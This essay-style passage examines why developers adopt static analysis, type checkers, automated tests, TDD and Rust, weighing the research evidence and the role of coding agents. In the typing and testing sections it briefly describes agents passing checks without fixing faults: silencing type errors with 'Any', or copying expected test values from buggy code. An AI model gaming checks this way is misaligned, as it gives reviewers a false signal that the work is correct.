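An analyzer's designers can usually reduce false alarms by having it report only near-certain faults, but it will then miss more real ones. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* acknowledges that many problems that fail the test for compiler checks are still serious. All the analyses Google had deployed widely by 2018 were relatively simple, partly because more complex ones would have needed a great deal of work to reduce their false alarms. Facebook chose more complex analyses. Its engineers looked at the faults developers had fixed in 2017 and found that in some categories, including null variables and security issues, more than half involved code spread over several procedures. An analyzer that examines one procedure at a time would have missed those faults.

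People who work with security tools often object to the emphasis on keeping false alarms low. Ami, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *False negative*, interviewed 20 practitioners, and nearly all would accept many false alarms to avoid missing a vulnerability. Earlier research had put the acceptable share of false alarms at no more than 20%, but most of these practitioners would go far higher, and some accepted 80% or more. One, who works on car sensors, said that a missed fault is the one "going to kill you". Another would check 100 false alarms if there were genuine faults to find. Checking 101 warnings at 10 minutes each to find a single fault would take about 17 hours, which is worthwhile if the fault would cost millions but not if it would only waste an afternoon.

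People's tolerance for false alarms at work may differ from what they tell an interviewer. The practitioner who said he would check 100 false alarms had rejected the commercial tools he tried because they found no genuine faults. Another had told an employer that a tool with 80% false alarms was a waste of time. The researchers also recruited people with experience of security tools, most of them in organizations that invest in security, so the participants probably tolerate more false alarms than the average developer.

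Their objection to letting developers define a false alarm holds however much noise they would tolerate. One practitioner said that junior developers don't understand the impact of a vulnerability. Another warned that people dismiss a new warning because it resembles an old one that proved harmless. Under Google's definition, both mistakes would count against the tool, and if enough developers made them, the team could switch off a working check. In terms of the earlier inequality, the not-useful rate reflects the harm a fault does to the developer but omits most of the harm it does to everyone else.

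A company can avoid some of this conflict by sending noisy warnings to people whose job is to read them. Facebook's security analyzer, Zoncolan, traces data from untrusted sources, such as a web form, to places where it could do damage. Security engineers see all of its alarms. Ordinary developers get automatic comments only from the most reliable categories, and an on-call security engineer reviews the less certain alarms about new changes. When *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* appeared, only about a third of Zoncolan's categories ran on new changes. In six months, these stopped 211 severe security problems before the code was merged, while scans of existing code found 122. The tool accounted for 43.3% of the severe security bugs that the company detected. Facebook can afford specialists to review uncertain alarms, but a small team without them has to choose between putting up with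 false alarms and missing some faults.

### Filtering warnings with language models

Language models could weaken this trade-off by doing the first round of triage. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, the best methods combined a model with conventional static analysis and removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms in Tencent's software while keeping most of the real faults. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 warnings, 50 of them real, and each takes 10 minutes to check. A developer would then spend 200 minutes per real fault. A filter that removed 96% of the false alarms and kept every real fault would leave 38 false alarms and 50 real faults, reducing the time to less than 18 minutes per real fault. If checking took that much less time, many more developers might use the tool without being told to.

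The saving depends on the filter keeping the real bugs. A model can confirm a bug by finding one way of running the program that triggers it, but dismissing a warning safely is harder because the model has to be right that no such way exists. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) tested both abilities on 200 warnings about Android device drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made the final decision, the filters discarded between 11 and 18 of the 40 bugs, depending on the method.

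The paper's own system, EVIDENT, uses the model only to pick out the code that bears on a warning and write a small test program around it. A conventional analyzer then examines that program and decides whether the fault can occur. The analyzer would be too slow to examine the whole driver so precisely. With four different models, EVIDENT removed 49% to 64% of the 160 false alarms and none of the 40 bugs. If each warning takes 10 minutes to check, that cuts the triage time per bug from 50 minutes to between 25 and 31. With so few bugs in the test, a true miss rate of several percent could have gone unnoticed.

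The GPT-5.5 filters scored 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points higher than EVIDENT in overall accuracy because they removed more false alarms. A developer who wants a short list might well prefer them. Nobody would see the bugs these filters discarded, so those bugs would not annoy anyone or add to a count of "Not useful" clicks.

Some filters also learn from developers' feedback. *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025) describes one that stores each warning a developer marks as false and retrains on it for that project. Over time, the tool should show fewer warnings and become more popular. But if developers wrongly dismiss a kind of vulnerability they don't understand, as practitioners interviewed by Ami and colleagues fear, the filter will learn to hide it from later developers too.

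## Type systems: adoption one file at a time

A type checker is a form of static analysis that compares how a program uses each value with the kind of value the programmer intended. These five lines are in Python:

```
def total(price: float, quantity: int) -> float:
    return price * quantity

print(total(20.0, 3))
print(total("20", 3))
```

The labels in the first line are type annotations, also called type hints. Here the price should be a decimal number (float), the quantity a whole number (int) and the result another decimal number. The first call prints 60.0. In the second call the price is text, as it might be if it came straight from a web form. Python ignores annotations when it runs a program, and it multiplies text by repeating it, so the second call prints 202020. A type checker would report this mistake before the program ran. It would not detect a plus sign typed in place of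 the multiplication sign, because adding the two numbers also gives a decimal number.

Python has had optional type annotations since 2015. JavaScript, the main language of web pages, has none, but Microsoft's TypeScript adds them.

### Starting with one file

Both systems use gradual typing, which lets annotated and unannotated code work together in one program. *How do third-party Python libraries use type annotations?* (Asare and Nadi, 2026) illustrates this with three versions of a function that adds two values. The first has no annotations, the second annotates one input, and the third annotates both inputs and the result. All three run the same way. A programmer who doesn't want to work out a type can write "Any", and the checker will then accept any value.

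A team can therefore annotate only its most troublesome file and leave the rest unchecked. If a project has 400 files and each takes half an hour to annotate, a team whose checker needed complete annotations would have to work for 200 hours before learning whether the tool was useful. With gradual typing, it can get a first idea after half an hour. In Rogers's terms, the practice has high trialability and is compatible with existing code. By contrast, a compiler such as Rust's won't build a program until all of it passes the checks.

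Companies can use the same flexibility to introduce a requirement. Zip, which makes purchasing software, exempted all its existing code when it adopted Pyright, Microsoft's type checker for Python, to reduce friction. It then blocked any change that introduced a new type error. Because the check was mandatory for new code, Pyright's use at Zip is poor evidence of what the company's engineers would have chosen.

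A few annotated files prevent fewer faults than one might expect. Some checkers report errors only in functions with at least one annotation, as *PyTy* (2024) notes of Meta's checker Pyre. To check a call from one function to another, such a tool needs annotations at both ends. Without them on the calling function, it doesn't look inside, and without them on the other function, it doesn't know what to expect. If a share p of all functions have annotations, and they are spread at random, then

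share of calls checked = p × p

With annotations on 20% of functions, the tool checks 4% of calls. At 50% it checks 25%, and at 90% it checks 81%. The formula underestimates the share of calls checked in most projects, because functions in the same file tend to call each other and to be annotated together. Some checkers can also infer missing types. Annotations help anyone reading a function straight away, even if no other function has them.

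### Which benefit users name

Type annotations help an editor suggest valid completions, jump to a type's definition, and show what a function expects. They also serve as documentation for colleagues. These conveniences are part of b, the immediate benefit in the earlier inequality. Catching faults belongs partly to b, because it saves the programmer some debugging, and partly to the uncertain benefit of preventing a later failure.

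Python users say types help them catch bugs earlier, but they list more conveniences than safety benefits. A survey by contributors from JetBrains, Meta and the wider Python community received 1,241 responses in 2025. Meta (2025) summarized what respondents said they loved about Python's types in five themes: catching bugs earlier, the freedom to adopt types gradually, readable code, better editor support, and the type system's flexibility and features. Meta did not publish a count for each theme, so its summary doesn't show which benefit matters most.

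Where developers put annotations also suggests that they write many of them for human readers. *Type Hints in Python Libraries and Frameworks* (Magalhães, Petrillo and Montandon, 2026) removed annotations from popular Python libraries one at a time and tested whether Pyright could infer a type in each one's place. Developers had annotated 13.8% of the 3.7 million parameters, return values and variables examined, and Pyright could infer some type for about 88% of those annotated. The annotations can still help catch faults, because an inferred type can't record what the programmer meant. Without "float" in the example above, a checker would have no basis for flagging a price of "20".

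In the 2025 survey, 86% of respondents said they used type hints "always" or "often". They may not represent Python programmers in general, because, as Meta warns, people who like types are more likely to answer a survey about them. Regular use was highest among people with five to ten years of Python experience (93%) and lowest among those with more than ten (80%), some of whom may work on old code that is hard to convert.

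Even in these samples, some people needed a reason to use types beyond the benefits of the types themselves. Meta (2024) reports that 29% of the more than 1,000 respondents to the 2024 survey gave reasons for not using types, most commonly that nobody required them to. *2024 Python Typing Survey Analysis* (2024), an early look at 730 of the responses, found nine people who loved "nothing" about Python's types. Five of the nine always used them, perhaps because of a rule at work or because they found types useful but unpleasant.

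Learning to use types is the main obstacle. In a 2026 talk, *Typing Summit*, Python's creator Guido van Rossum presented 819 answers from the 2025 survey about the hardest part of using types. Complexity and the learning curve accounted for 19% of them, and advanced features for another 17%. Respondents also complained that Python doesn't enforce annotations, which makes it harder to persuade colleagues to use them and to trust the ones already there. Being able to stop at any point makes it easier for developers to start using types, but each developer still depends on colleagues who may never use them.

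### How many faults types catch

To test the preventive benefit, Gao, Bird and Barr (2017) added type annotations to JavaScript code with known, real bugs and counted how many a checker would have caught, trying both TypeScript and Facebook's Flow. *Do Developers Read Type Information?* (2026) gives the result as 60 of 400 bugs, or 15%, and concludes that neither tool was particularly effective. Sampling error alone would put the rate for similar bugs between about 11.5% and 18.5%.

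The count probably misses part of the benefit of types, because a programmer who works with a checker running will correct many mistakes within seconds, and those mistakes never become known bugs. But it could also overstate the benefit, because researchers who know that a piece of code contains a bug may annotate it more carefully than a busy programmer would.

Annotations also helped in a smaller test on Python. Asare and Nadi report that Xu and colleagues ran three checkers on code with 40 bugs. The checkers detected 14 before the researchers added annotations and 29 afterwards. The final rate, 73%, is far above the 15% for JavaScript, probably because the two teams chose their bugs differently. The increase after annotation is more informative than that difference, and suggests that a checker without annotations misses many faults it could otherwise find.

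Neither test measured whether types help people do their work. Hanenberg and colleagues studied this in controlled experiments, in which programmers carried out set tasks with and without static types. In one experiment with 33 participants, as Magalhães and colleagues summarize it, types helped the participants find their way around the code and reduced the effort of maintaining it. Programmers can notice this benefit for themselves. Because the researchers controlled the tasks, the experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of existing projects, but 33 people doing set tasks can't show how many faults reach customers.

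Comparisons of existing projects are much larger and harder to interpret. Ray, Posnett and colleagues (2014) compared 17 languages on GitHub and found that 11 were associated with more or fewer defects than expected. Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019), in *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality*, tried to repeat the analysis with the original team's data and code. They first found an association for ten languages, then for seven after cleaning the data, and for only four after further corrections, with effects they called "exceedingly small". They could not repeat some other parts of the study because code was missing and the data had discrepancies.

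In *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019*, the original researchers, Ray, Devanbu and Filkov (2019), object that their critics overstated the study's claims. They had reported only a weak association in the 2017 version of their paper, and had warned that it might come from something else, such as the personalities of people who prefer strict languages. If careful programmers are drawn to typed languages, their projects will have fewer bugs even if the types do nothing. The two teams disagree about whether the original analysis can be rescued, but neither version of it shows that a team would have fewer bugs if it switched to a typed language.

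Comparing only JavaScript and TypeScript avoids some of these difficulties, since TypeScript is an extension of JavaScript. Bogner and Merkel compared GitHub applications in the two languages in *To Type or Not to Type?* (2022). The TypeScript code was easier to understand and better by their measures of code quality, but it was not less prone to bugs. Bugs in the TypeScript projects also took about a day longer to fix on average (33.04 days against 31.86). Teams may choose TypeScript for larger or more difficult projects, which would hide a real reduction in bugs.

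These studies give fair evidence that types help people read and change code, and weaker evidence that types greatly reduce the number of faults. Programmers adopted types before the question was settled. They could see code completion working in their own editors on the first afternoon, whereas establishing a lower fault rate would take years of records.

### Annotations that nobody checks

Python doesn't check type annotations when it runs code, so a project can have them and get little protection from them. Early studies found few projects with any annotations. Rak-amnouykit and colleagues (2020) looked at more than 70,000 repositories, and *The Evolution of Type Annotations in Python* (Di Grazia and Pradel, 2022) covered 9,655 projects. The two 2026 studies examined libraries, which other people's programs rely on, and found annotations in most of them.

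| Study | Sample | Share with any annotation | Extent of annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rak-amnouykit and colleagues | 70,826 repositories | 3.8% | not given |
| Di Grazia and Pradel | 9,655 projects | 6.9% | under 10% of possible places, in projects with annotations |
| Asare and Nadi | 11,021 libraries | 83.4% | median of 19.7% of functions, in libraries with annotations |
| Magalhães and colleagues | 152 popular libraries | 91% | median of 13.6% of parameters, return values and variables |

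The samples are too different for the table to show a trend, but coverage was low in every study that measured it. Asare and Nadi found that among libraries that had adopted annotations, coverage held steady in 60% and grew steadily in 18%, while 4% later gave annotations up. Where coverage holds steady, developers must still be annotating some new functions, so they are still interested but have settled for partial coverage.

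The clearest sign of missing checks is in the older data. Rak-amnouykit and colleagues ran mypy, the most widely used type checker for Python, on the 2,678 repositories that had annotations, and only 15% passed. A failure doesn't prove that a program is faulty. *Python 3 Types in the Wild* (2022), Never Work in Theory's review of the study, suggests that mypy may have raised false alarms because it is very conservative. Checkers also disagree, so some projects may have passed a different one. But few of the projects that failed can have required a clean mypy result before accepting changes.

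Like a comment, an annotation that no tool checks can be wrong. Someone who reads "price: float" may leave out a test for text because the annotation seems to rule it out. The developer who wrote the annotation still gets most of the convenience, since an editor bases its suggestions on annotations whether or not they are correct. Developers therefore have an immediate reason to write annotations but much less reason to run the checker on all of them.

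Library developers also seem to annotate where they themselves benefit most. Magalhães and colleagues looked at libraries with at least 10% coverage and found annotations on a median of 46% of parameters and 36% of return values, but only 6% of variables. They conclude that developers use types mainly to tell other people how to call their functions. Asare and Nadi separated public functions, which a library offers its users, from internal ones, and found that developers gave priority to the internal ones in 63% of libraries. The two results are compatible because internal functions have parameters and return values too. In terms of the earlier inequality, annotations on internal functions mostly save the developers' own time, whereas those on public functions also prevent mistakes in other people's programs.

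### TypeScript's growth and coding agents

TypeScript became the most-used language on GitHub in August 2025. It had 2.63 million contributors, 66% more than a year earlier and about 42,000 more than Python, according to Linuxiac's *TypeScript Overtakes Python to Become GitHub's #1 Programming Language in 2025* (2025). Anders Hejlsberg, who led its design to help large teams manage JavaScript code, was surprised by its success. In GitHub's *TypeScript's rise in the AI era* (2025), he recalls thinking it might attract a quarter of the JavaScript community.

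GitHub attributes part of this growth to AI. On its page for the *Octoverse* (2026) report, it describes type systems as "the safety net for code you didn't write yourself". The argument is plausible, but GitHub is not neutral, because its owner, Microsoft, created TypeScript and sells AI coding assistants.

The timing is evidence against the main cause being coding agents, which carry out a whole programming task from an instruction. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents drafted 17% of the pull requests (proposed changes to a project) on GitHub in March 2026 and more than 40% in September. These figures are minimums, because GitHub counts only the agents it can detect. TypeScript took the lead seven months before the March figure. Simpler assistants, which suggest the next lines or answer questions in a chat, were already common when it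 did and could have contributed.

Python's growth also counts against the claim. GitHub's *What the fastest-growing tools reveal about how software is being built* reports that Python's contributors increased by 48.78% over the same year. Together with Linuxiac's figures, this implies that Python gained about 850,000 contributors and TypeScript about 1.05 million. If programmers were choosing languages mainly for the protection of types, Python should not have grown nearly as much, because its types are optional and unenforced. A simpler explanation for some of TypeScript's lead is that popular web frameworks now create new projects in TypeScript by default.

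AI could still make types more attractive, because a coding agent can use type errors as feedback. After each edit, the agent runs the checker, which returns the line number, the type it expected and the type it found. The agent then corrects the code and runs the checker again, often before a person has seen any of it. In the example at the start of this section, it would learn that the price was text and could convert it to a number. Reviewers can easily miss a mistake that affects several files. About 87% of the pull requests that agents start change more than one file, compared with 79% of the others (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*).

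This arrangement changes the effort types require more than the benefit they bring. The agent writes the annotations, reads the warnings and handles the complicated features that survey respondents find hardest, so the engineer has much less to do. People have also begun using AI to learn about types, and over 400 respondents to the 2025 Python survey said they used chatbots for help with them. An agent may also pick a typed language for a new project when the engineer has expressed no preference, so the engineer adopts types without deciding to.

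An agent can also remove a type error without fixing the fault. It could label the price "Any", and the checker would then accept the text while the program still printed 202020. Library developers have mostly avoided this shortcut. In the libraries Asare and Nadi studied, the median share of public function parameters labelled "Any" was 2.33%. But if a team accepts an agent's work whenever the checker passes, the agent can easily get around the check unless the team also limits the use of "Any". GitHub's counts of contributors and pull requests can't show how often this happens, or whether the checker's feedback reduces faults overall. To test the effect on faults directly, researchers could give the same agents the same tasks with the checker on and off, and count the faults left in the finished programs.

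## Automated testing: delayed payoff and visible norms

A type checker would miss a plus sign typed in place of the multiplication sign in the price function above. A test can catch it:

```
def test_total():
    assert total(20.0, 3) == 60.0
```

The test fails unless the condition after "assert" is true. With the plus sign, the function would return 23.0. An engineer who has just written the function and tried it by hand learns little from this test. It becomes useful months later, when somebody, often a colleague, rewrites the function to handle discounts and breaks the ordinary case.

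Suppose the test takes 30 minutes to write, and people change the code it covers 40 times over the next two years. One change in 20 breaks the code, and each time the test saves an hour of debugging. The expected saving is 40 × 1/20 × 60, or 120 minutes, which is four times as long as the test took to write. But an author who makes only a fifth of those changes gets back 24 minutes and loses 6 overall. The author's share of the avoided loss is therefore smaller than the friction in the earlier inequality. The friction is also higher than 30 minutes, because somebody has to update the test whenever the team changes the function's behavior on purpose.

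Some tests do help right away. A programmer working on a complicated calculation may need to try it 50 times in an afternoon, and a test takes less effort than typing in the same numbers each time.

### Running the tests on every change

Continuous integration makes the benefit of a test arrive sooner, because a server runs the tests on every proposed change. The colleague who broke the price calculation finds out while they still remember what they did, and they don't have to decide whether to run the tests. Otherwise, they might hear about the error from a customer weeks later and then have to work out which of many changes caused it. Writing the test takes its author just as much work, but on a busy project somebody may benefit from it the next day.

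Test results take longer to arrive from the server than from a programmer's own machine. *Developer Testing in the IDE* (Beller, Gousios and colleagues, 2019) puts the average wait for a continuous integration result at about 20 minutes, whereas half of the test runs it recorded in programmers' editors finished within half a second. Some developers working on the user interface of Eclipse, a popular editor, accept the wait because running the tests themselves would make their computers unusable for a while. They send in untested changes and let the server run the tests, and the project accepts a change only if its tests pass.

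Tests can raise false alarms too. A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, perhaps because it depends on how quickly another program responds. Beller and colleagues found that an average of 12% of a project's tests were flaky, although at least half of the projects had none. If every change has to pass 20 flaky tests, and each fails at random 2% of the time, the chance of at least one false failure is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A developer who sees false failures on a third of changes will soon start rerunning failed tests without reading them.

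### What developers do and what they say

Beller and colleagues recorded what 2,443 developers did in four editors over two and a half years, using plug-ins the developers had installed themselves. The recordings add up to about 161 years of full-time work. Many of the developers also answered questions about their testing when they registered a project.

| Question | Developers' answer | Recorded behavior |
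|---|---|---|
| How much of your time goes on tests? | 49% on average | 28% on average |
| Does the project have tests written with JUnit, the standard Java tool? | Yes (this group only) | Test activity in 43% of these projects |
| Does the project follow test-driven development? | Yes, in 574 projects | Some sign of it in 47 of the 574 |

Only 594 of the 3,508 projects had tests that the developer could run from the editor. Even in those projects, developers ran a test in just 8% of their sessions. In the sessions when they did, they ran tests about 15 times. The number of test runs correlated more strongly with changes to the tests (0.65) than with changes to the product's code (0.39). Developers therefore seem to have used tests mostly while working on the tests themselves, and less often as a preventive check that a change to the product had broken nothing.

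The plug-ins could not detect tests that developers ran from the command line or left to a server to run, so the 8% understates how often tests ran. Many users also contributed too little data for their tests to show up. Among the 181 most active users, test activity appeared in 73% of the projects that were supposed to have JUnit tests. The 49% estimate may be partly an artifact of the slider developers used to give it, which started at 50%, though they had to move it before they could continue. On the other hand, the researchers had advertised their main plug-in to people interested in testing, who presumably test more than most developers.

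These explanations account for only part of the gap between answers and behavior. Witschey and colleagues' survey also relied on self-reports, so it may have overstated the use of security tools.

### Writing the test first

In test-driven development (TDD), a programmer writes a small test before the code it checks, watches it fail, writes enough code to make it pass, and then tidies the code. The test is immediately useful because the programmer knows that piece of code is finished when the test passes.

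The best-known evidence from industry comes from Nagappan, Maximilien and colleagues (2008), who studied one team at IBM and three at Microsoft that used test-driven development (TDD). They compared each team with another that worked on the same product under the same senior manager but did not use TDD. None of the teams knew during development that they would be in a study, according to InfoQ's *Empirical Studies Show Test Driven Development Improves Quality* (2009). The TDD teams had fewer defects per thousand lines of code before release, with reductions ranging from 39% at IBM to 91% in Microsoft's Visual Studio group, according to figures reproduced in the blog post *study on benefits of tdd*. Managers estimated that TDD had added 15% to 35% to the initial development time.

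Whether TDD saves time overall depends on how much time each defect would take up later. Suppose a feature would take 100 hours to build without TDD and would contain 20 defects. In the least favorable combination of these results, TDD adds 35 hours and prevents 8 defects, so it saves time if each defect would have taken up more than about 4.4 hours. In the most favorable, it adds 15 hours and prevents 18 defects, and the threshold falls to 50 minutes. The teams thought that lower maintenance costs made up for the extra time, but the researchers did not measure this. A developer who has to deliver the feature this month and won't be maintaining it would still spend the extra 15 to 35 hours, regardless of any time saved later.

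The case studies also do not show that writing the test first made the difference. Nobody assigned teams to TDD at random, and the teams that took it up may have been more careful already. The comparison teams may also have written fewer tests, in which case the benefit could come from having tests at all.

*On the Effectiveness of the Test-First Approach to Programming* (Erdogmus, Morisio and Torchiano, 2005) had already separated these two possibilities in a controlled experiment with students. One group wrote tests before the code and the other wrote them after. The test-first students wrote more tests on average, and students who wrote more tests tended to be more productive. The minimum quality of their work rose with the number of tests, whichever order they used. *Research Supports The Effectiveness of TDD* (2008), a programmer's blog post, concludes that people who don't care for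 TDD should still write automated tests. That seems a fair reading, and it suggests that TDD helps mainly by getting people to write tests they would otherwise put off.

Other experiments give less consistent results. In one, professionals worked in pairs on very small programs. The pairs using TDD passed 18% more of the researchers' checks than the control group but took about 16% longer, so the extra time may explain some of the gain. A 2006 review of 13 studies, which InfoQ summarizes, found better quality mainly in companies and less obvious effects in academic settings. When Beller and colleagues surveyed the research, about as many studies seemed to show no effect or a harmful one as showed a benefit.

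The results may be weak partly because people assigned to TDD don't really do it. Beller and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Romano and colleagues in which both novices and experts applied the method only superficially and found writing a failing test demotivating. In the editor recordings, 136 of the 2,443 developers did any TDD under a lenient definition, and 16 of them used it for more than a fifth of their work.

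Some teams do keep up automated testing. *A Longitudinal Study of the Use of a Test-Driven Development Practice in Industry*, by Sanchez, Williams and Maximilien, describes an IBM team that used test-driven development (TDD) for five years and more than ten releases, writing tests before or alongside the code. Quality stayed better than before TDD, and the team built up many automated tests. A team that stays with one product for five years gets much of the delayed benefit itself. Two of the three researchers worked at IBM, so this is partly an insider's account.

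The adoption of TDD at IBM also fits Rogers's idea of a cue-to-action. Maximilien and Williams report that a group writing software for shop equipment had expected its defect rate to fall with each revision, but it hadn't. Its developers and managers were therefore open to new approaches when the researchers proposed TDD, and defects later fell by about half. The group had experienced this problem itself, whereas the attacks that failed to persuade maintainers to sign their software had happened to other companies.

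### How testing became expected

An employer can also try to make testing a matter of professional pride. In 2006, volunteers at Google began putting up one-page flyers about testing in the company's toilets, under the name "Testing on the Toilet". The same movement ran Test Certified, which graded teams on a series of levels, starting with basic steps such as setting up continuous integration and measuring how much code the tests covered. Google engineers credit the campaign with changing the company's habits, but this is their own account, and it has no comparison group of similar teams that saw no flyers and earned no levels. There is better evidence that the flyers affected tool use. Google researchers reported in 2019, from six years of usage records, that a flyer generally increased use of the tool it described, though this doesn't show that engineers wrote more tests.

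The online marketplace Etsy made a similar effort on a smaller scale. In Etsy's *Teaching Testing* (2014), an engineer describes writing a guide and exercises to establish testing skills as "a conscious value", alongside team rotations for new employees and group coding sessions. The account gives no measure of whether testing increased.

Open-source projects can't send their contributors on a course, but their work is public. On GitHub, anyone can see whether a project has tests and whether the latest change passed them. In 2013 researchers interviewed 33 active GitHub users about how this visibility influenced their testing, then checked the findings with a questionnaire that 569 members answered. The study relied on users' own accounts of what influences them, and Beller and colleagues' recordings give some reason to doubt such accounts.

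Many projects display badges, small images at the top of their description page that report such things as whether the tests pass. *Adding Sparkle to Social Coding* (Trockman, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) examined 294,941 packages on npm, the main public store of JavaScript code, and found badges on 46% of them. Of the 32 maintainers it surveyed, 88% considered badges an indicator of quality, compared with 53% of the 57 contributors, whom badges are partly meant to impress.

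Badges about quality are evidence that a package has tests. Of the packages that had them, 93.5% had tests, whereas the researchers could find no tests in 39.3% of packages overall. A project without tests can easily display a badge welcoming contributions, but would find it hard to keep displaying one with test results.

It is less clear whether badges change behavior. Trockman and colleagues followed 2,855 packages that already had tests, from nine months before each package first displayed a quality badge to nine months after. The test suites became slightly larger at about the time the badge appeared, but hardly grew any faster afterwards. Outside contributions improved more. In 324 packages, the share of proposed changes that included tests rose by 23% on average and then slowly declined. The decline was slower in packages that also displayed their test coverage. Most projects add a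 badge when they start using the tool behind it, and often while tidying up in other ways, so these results can't separate the effect of the badge from that of the tool or the tidying, and the researchers make no claim about cause.

A project may also adopt a tool because people connected to the project use it elsewhere. In *Heard It through the Gitvine*, Lamba, Trockman and colleagues (2020) used badges to date the spread of 12 testing and quality tools across npm. Adopting a tool was most strongly associated with sharing developers with a project that already used it, more so than with relying on that project's code. This agrees with the survey finding that people who have seen others use security tools are more likely to use them. But a developer who works on two projects may set up a familiar tool in the second without anyone there being persuaded by example.

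A randomized experiment gives another reason to doubt that visibility alone leads developers to adopt a tool. Researchers bought GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, for randomly chosen new Python packages and detected no effect on downloads or other signs of developers' interest. But stars show only that a project is popular, not how it works, so watching a colleague use a tool could still have an effect.

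### When coverage becomes the goal

Test coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during its tests. Low coverage is informative, since a test can't detect a fault in a line it never runs. High coverage is much less so. This test runs every line of the price function:

```
def test_total():
    total(20.0, 3)
```

The test covers 100% of the function but doesn't check the result, so it would still pass if the function added the numbers. The version at the start of this section has the same coverage and would catch the mistake.

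Test coverage is a reasonable guide to where tests are missing as long as nobody is rewarded for it. Once a team displays its coverage or sets a minimum, people have a reason to raise it in whatever way takes the least effort. One maintainer in Trockman and colleagues' survey said that new features tend to come with tests "as not to decrease coverage". That is the intended effect, but Trockman and colleagues also warn of people writing tests only to maximize coverage.

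A rule can have this effect even when every test is genuine. Suppose tests cover 800 of a project's 1,000 lines, and the project rejects any change that would lower coverage below 80%. A contributor adds 100 lines. With no new tests, coverage would fall to 800/1,100, or 73%, so the contributor has to cover 80 of the new lines. The easiest 80 to test are usually those that run in normal use. The contributor can then meet the target without testing the other 20, which may handle a lost connection or a corrupted file, where a fault could do more damage and a test takes longer to set up.

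A team could use a stricter measure, such as the share of planted faults that its tests detect. The test without an assertion would score badly, because it would still pass with the plus sign in place. But planting faults and rerunning the tests takes more computing time, and the result is harder to explain on a badge.

### Tests written by coding agents

Coding agents can write a test in seconds, and many do so without being asked. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this helps the agents themselves, using 5,000 attempts by six 2025 models to fix 500 real problems in Python projects. Claude Opus 4.5 created test files for 83.6% of the problems and solved 74.4%. GPT-5.2 created them for 2.4% and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

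Models differ in many ways besides testing, so the researchers also changed the instructions for four of them. They asked two to write new tests and told two not to.

| Model | Instruction | Problems solved before | Problems solved after | Change in text read per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
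| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in problems solved was statistically significant. Kimi read about half as much text when it wrote no tests, which matters because providers charge by the amount of text a model processes. But the results don't prove that tests are useless to an agent. For Kimi, they are consistent with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. The researchers ran each model only once per problem under each instruction, and an agent told not to write tests could still run the project's existing ones.

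The agents also used their tests more to inspect values than to check them. Claude Opus 4.5's test files contained about 20 statements per problem that printed a value and only about 5 that asserted what the value should be. Printing a value helps the agent understand the code while working on it, but an assertion can also catch errors later, when nobody is looking at the output.

The experiment could not measure that later protection, because each attempt ended once the fix had passed or failed. A test that saved a colleague an hour of debugging the following year would count here only as extra text to process. Chen and colleagues' results are therefore evidence about b, the immediate benefit, but not about the delayed payoff.

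Reducing the time a test takes could change human engineers' decisions a good deal. In the example at the start of this section, the author spent 30 minutes on a test and got back 24. If an agent writes the test and the author spends only 5 minutes giving instructions and reviewing the result, the author comes out 19 minutes ahead. The author's share of the benefit is the same, but the test now takes so little of the author's time that it is worth writing without any rule or badge.

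The calculation holds only if those 5 minutes are enough for a proper review. Agents also make it easy to produce tests that raise coverage but check little, and later developers, or their agents, then have more tests to maintain. In Chen and colleagues' study, over half of each model's assertions required one exact value. Such tests can fail after a harmless change, such as rewording a message.

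An agent may also take the expected value from the code it is supposed to check. If the price function already contained the plus sign, the agent could run it, see 23.0, and write a test that requires 23.0. The test would pass and coverage would rise, but the test would fail as soon as someone corrected the function.

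## Rust: when the safer choice also ships faster

A test catches a mistake only if somebody thought to write that test. Rust, a programming language that reached version 1.0 in 2015, guards against dangerous memory errors without relying on programmers to write tests for them. Its compiler rejects ordinary code that could contain some of these errors, and adds checks that stop the running program before the others can do damage.

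These mistakes are memory-safety faults. In C and C++, the programmer decides when a program requests and returns memory, and neither language checks that the program uses only memory it still holds. In a buffer overflow, the program writes past the end of the space set aside for some data. In a use-after-free, it uses memory it has already returned, which may by then hold something else. An attacker can sometimes exploit either fault to take over the program. *Benefits and Drawbacks of Adopting a Secure Programming Language* (Fulton, Chan and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates that such faults account for 60% to 70% of critical vulnerabilities in Chrome, Microsoft's products and other large systems.

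Most popular languages avoid these faults through garbage collection, which finds and frees unused memory while the program runs. This takes time and memory that an operating system or a small device may not be able to spare. Rust has no garbage collector, so it can replace C and C++ there.

### How the compiler rules out a fault

This program makes a list of two prices, keeps a reference to the first, adds a third price and then prints the first:

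```
fn main() {
    let mut prices = vec![20.0, 35.0];
    let first = &prices[0];
    prices.push(12.5);
    println!("{}", first);
}
```

The list may have no room for a third price. The program would then copy the list to a larger block of memory and free the old one, but "first" would still point to the old block. The equivalent C++ program compiles. It might print 20, print nonsense or crash, and the result might change from day to day.

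Rust rejects the program at the line that adds the third price. Every value in Rust has exactly one owner, a variable, and Rust frees the value's memory when the program leaves that variable's block of code. Other code can borrow the value through references. A value can have any number of references that only read it, or a single reference that can change it, but never both at once. The compiler's borrow checker enforces these rules. Here the program tries to change the list while "first", a reference that only reads it, is still in use. The programmer can fix the error by printing the first price before adding the third, or by copying the first price out of the list.

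Buffer overflows mostly need a different safeguard, because the compiler often can't determine which item in a list a program will access. Rust therefore checks the position while the program runs and stops the program if the position is outside the list.

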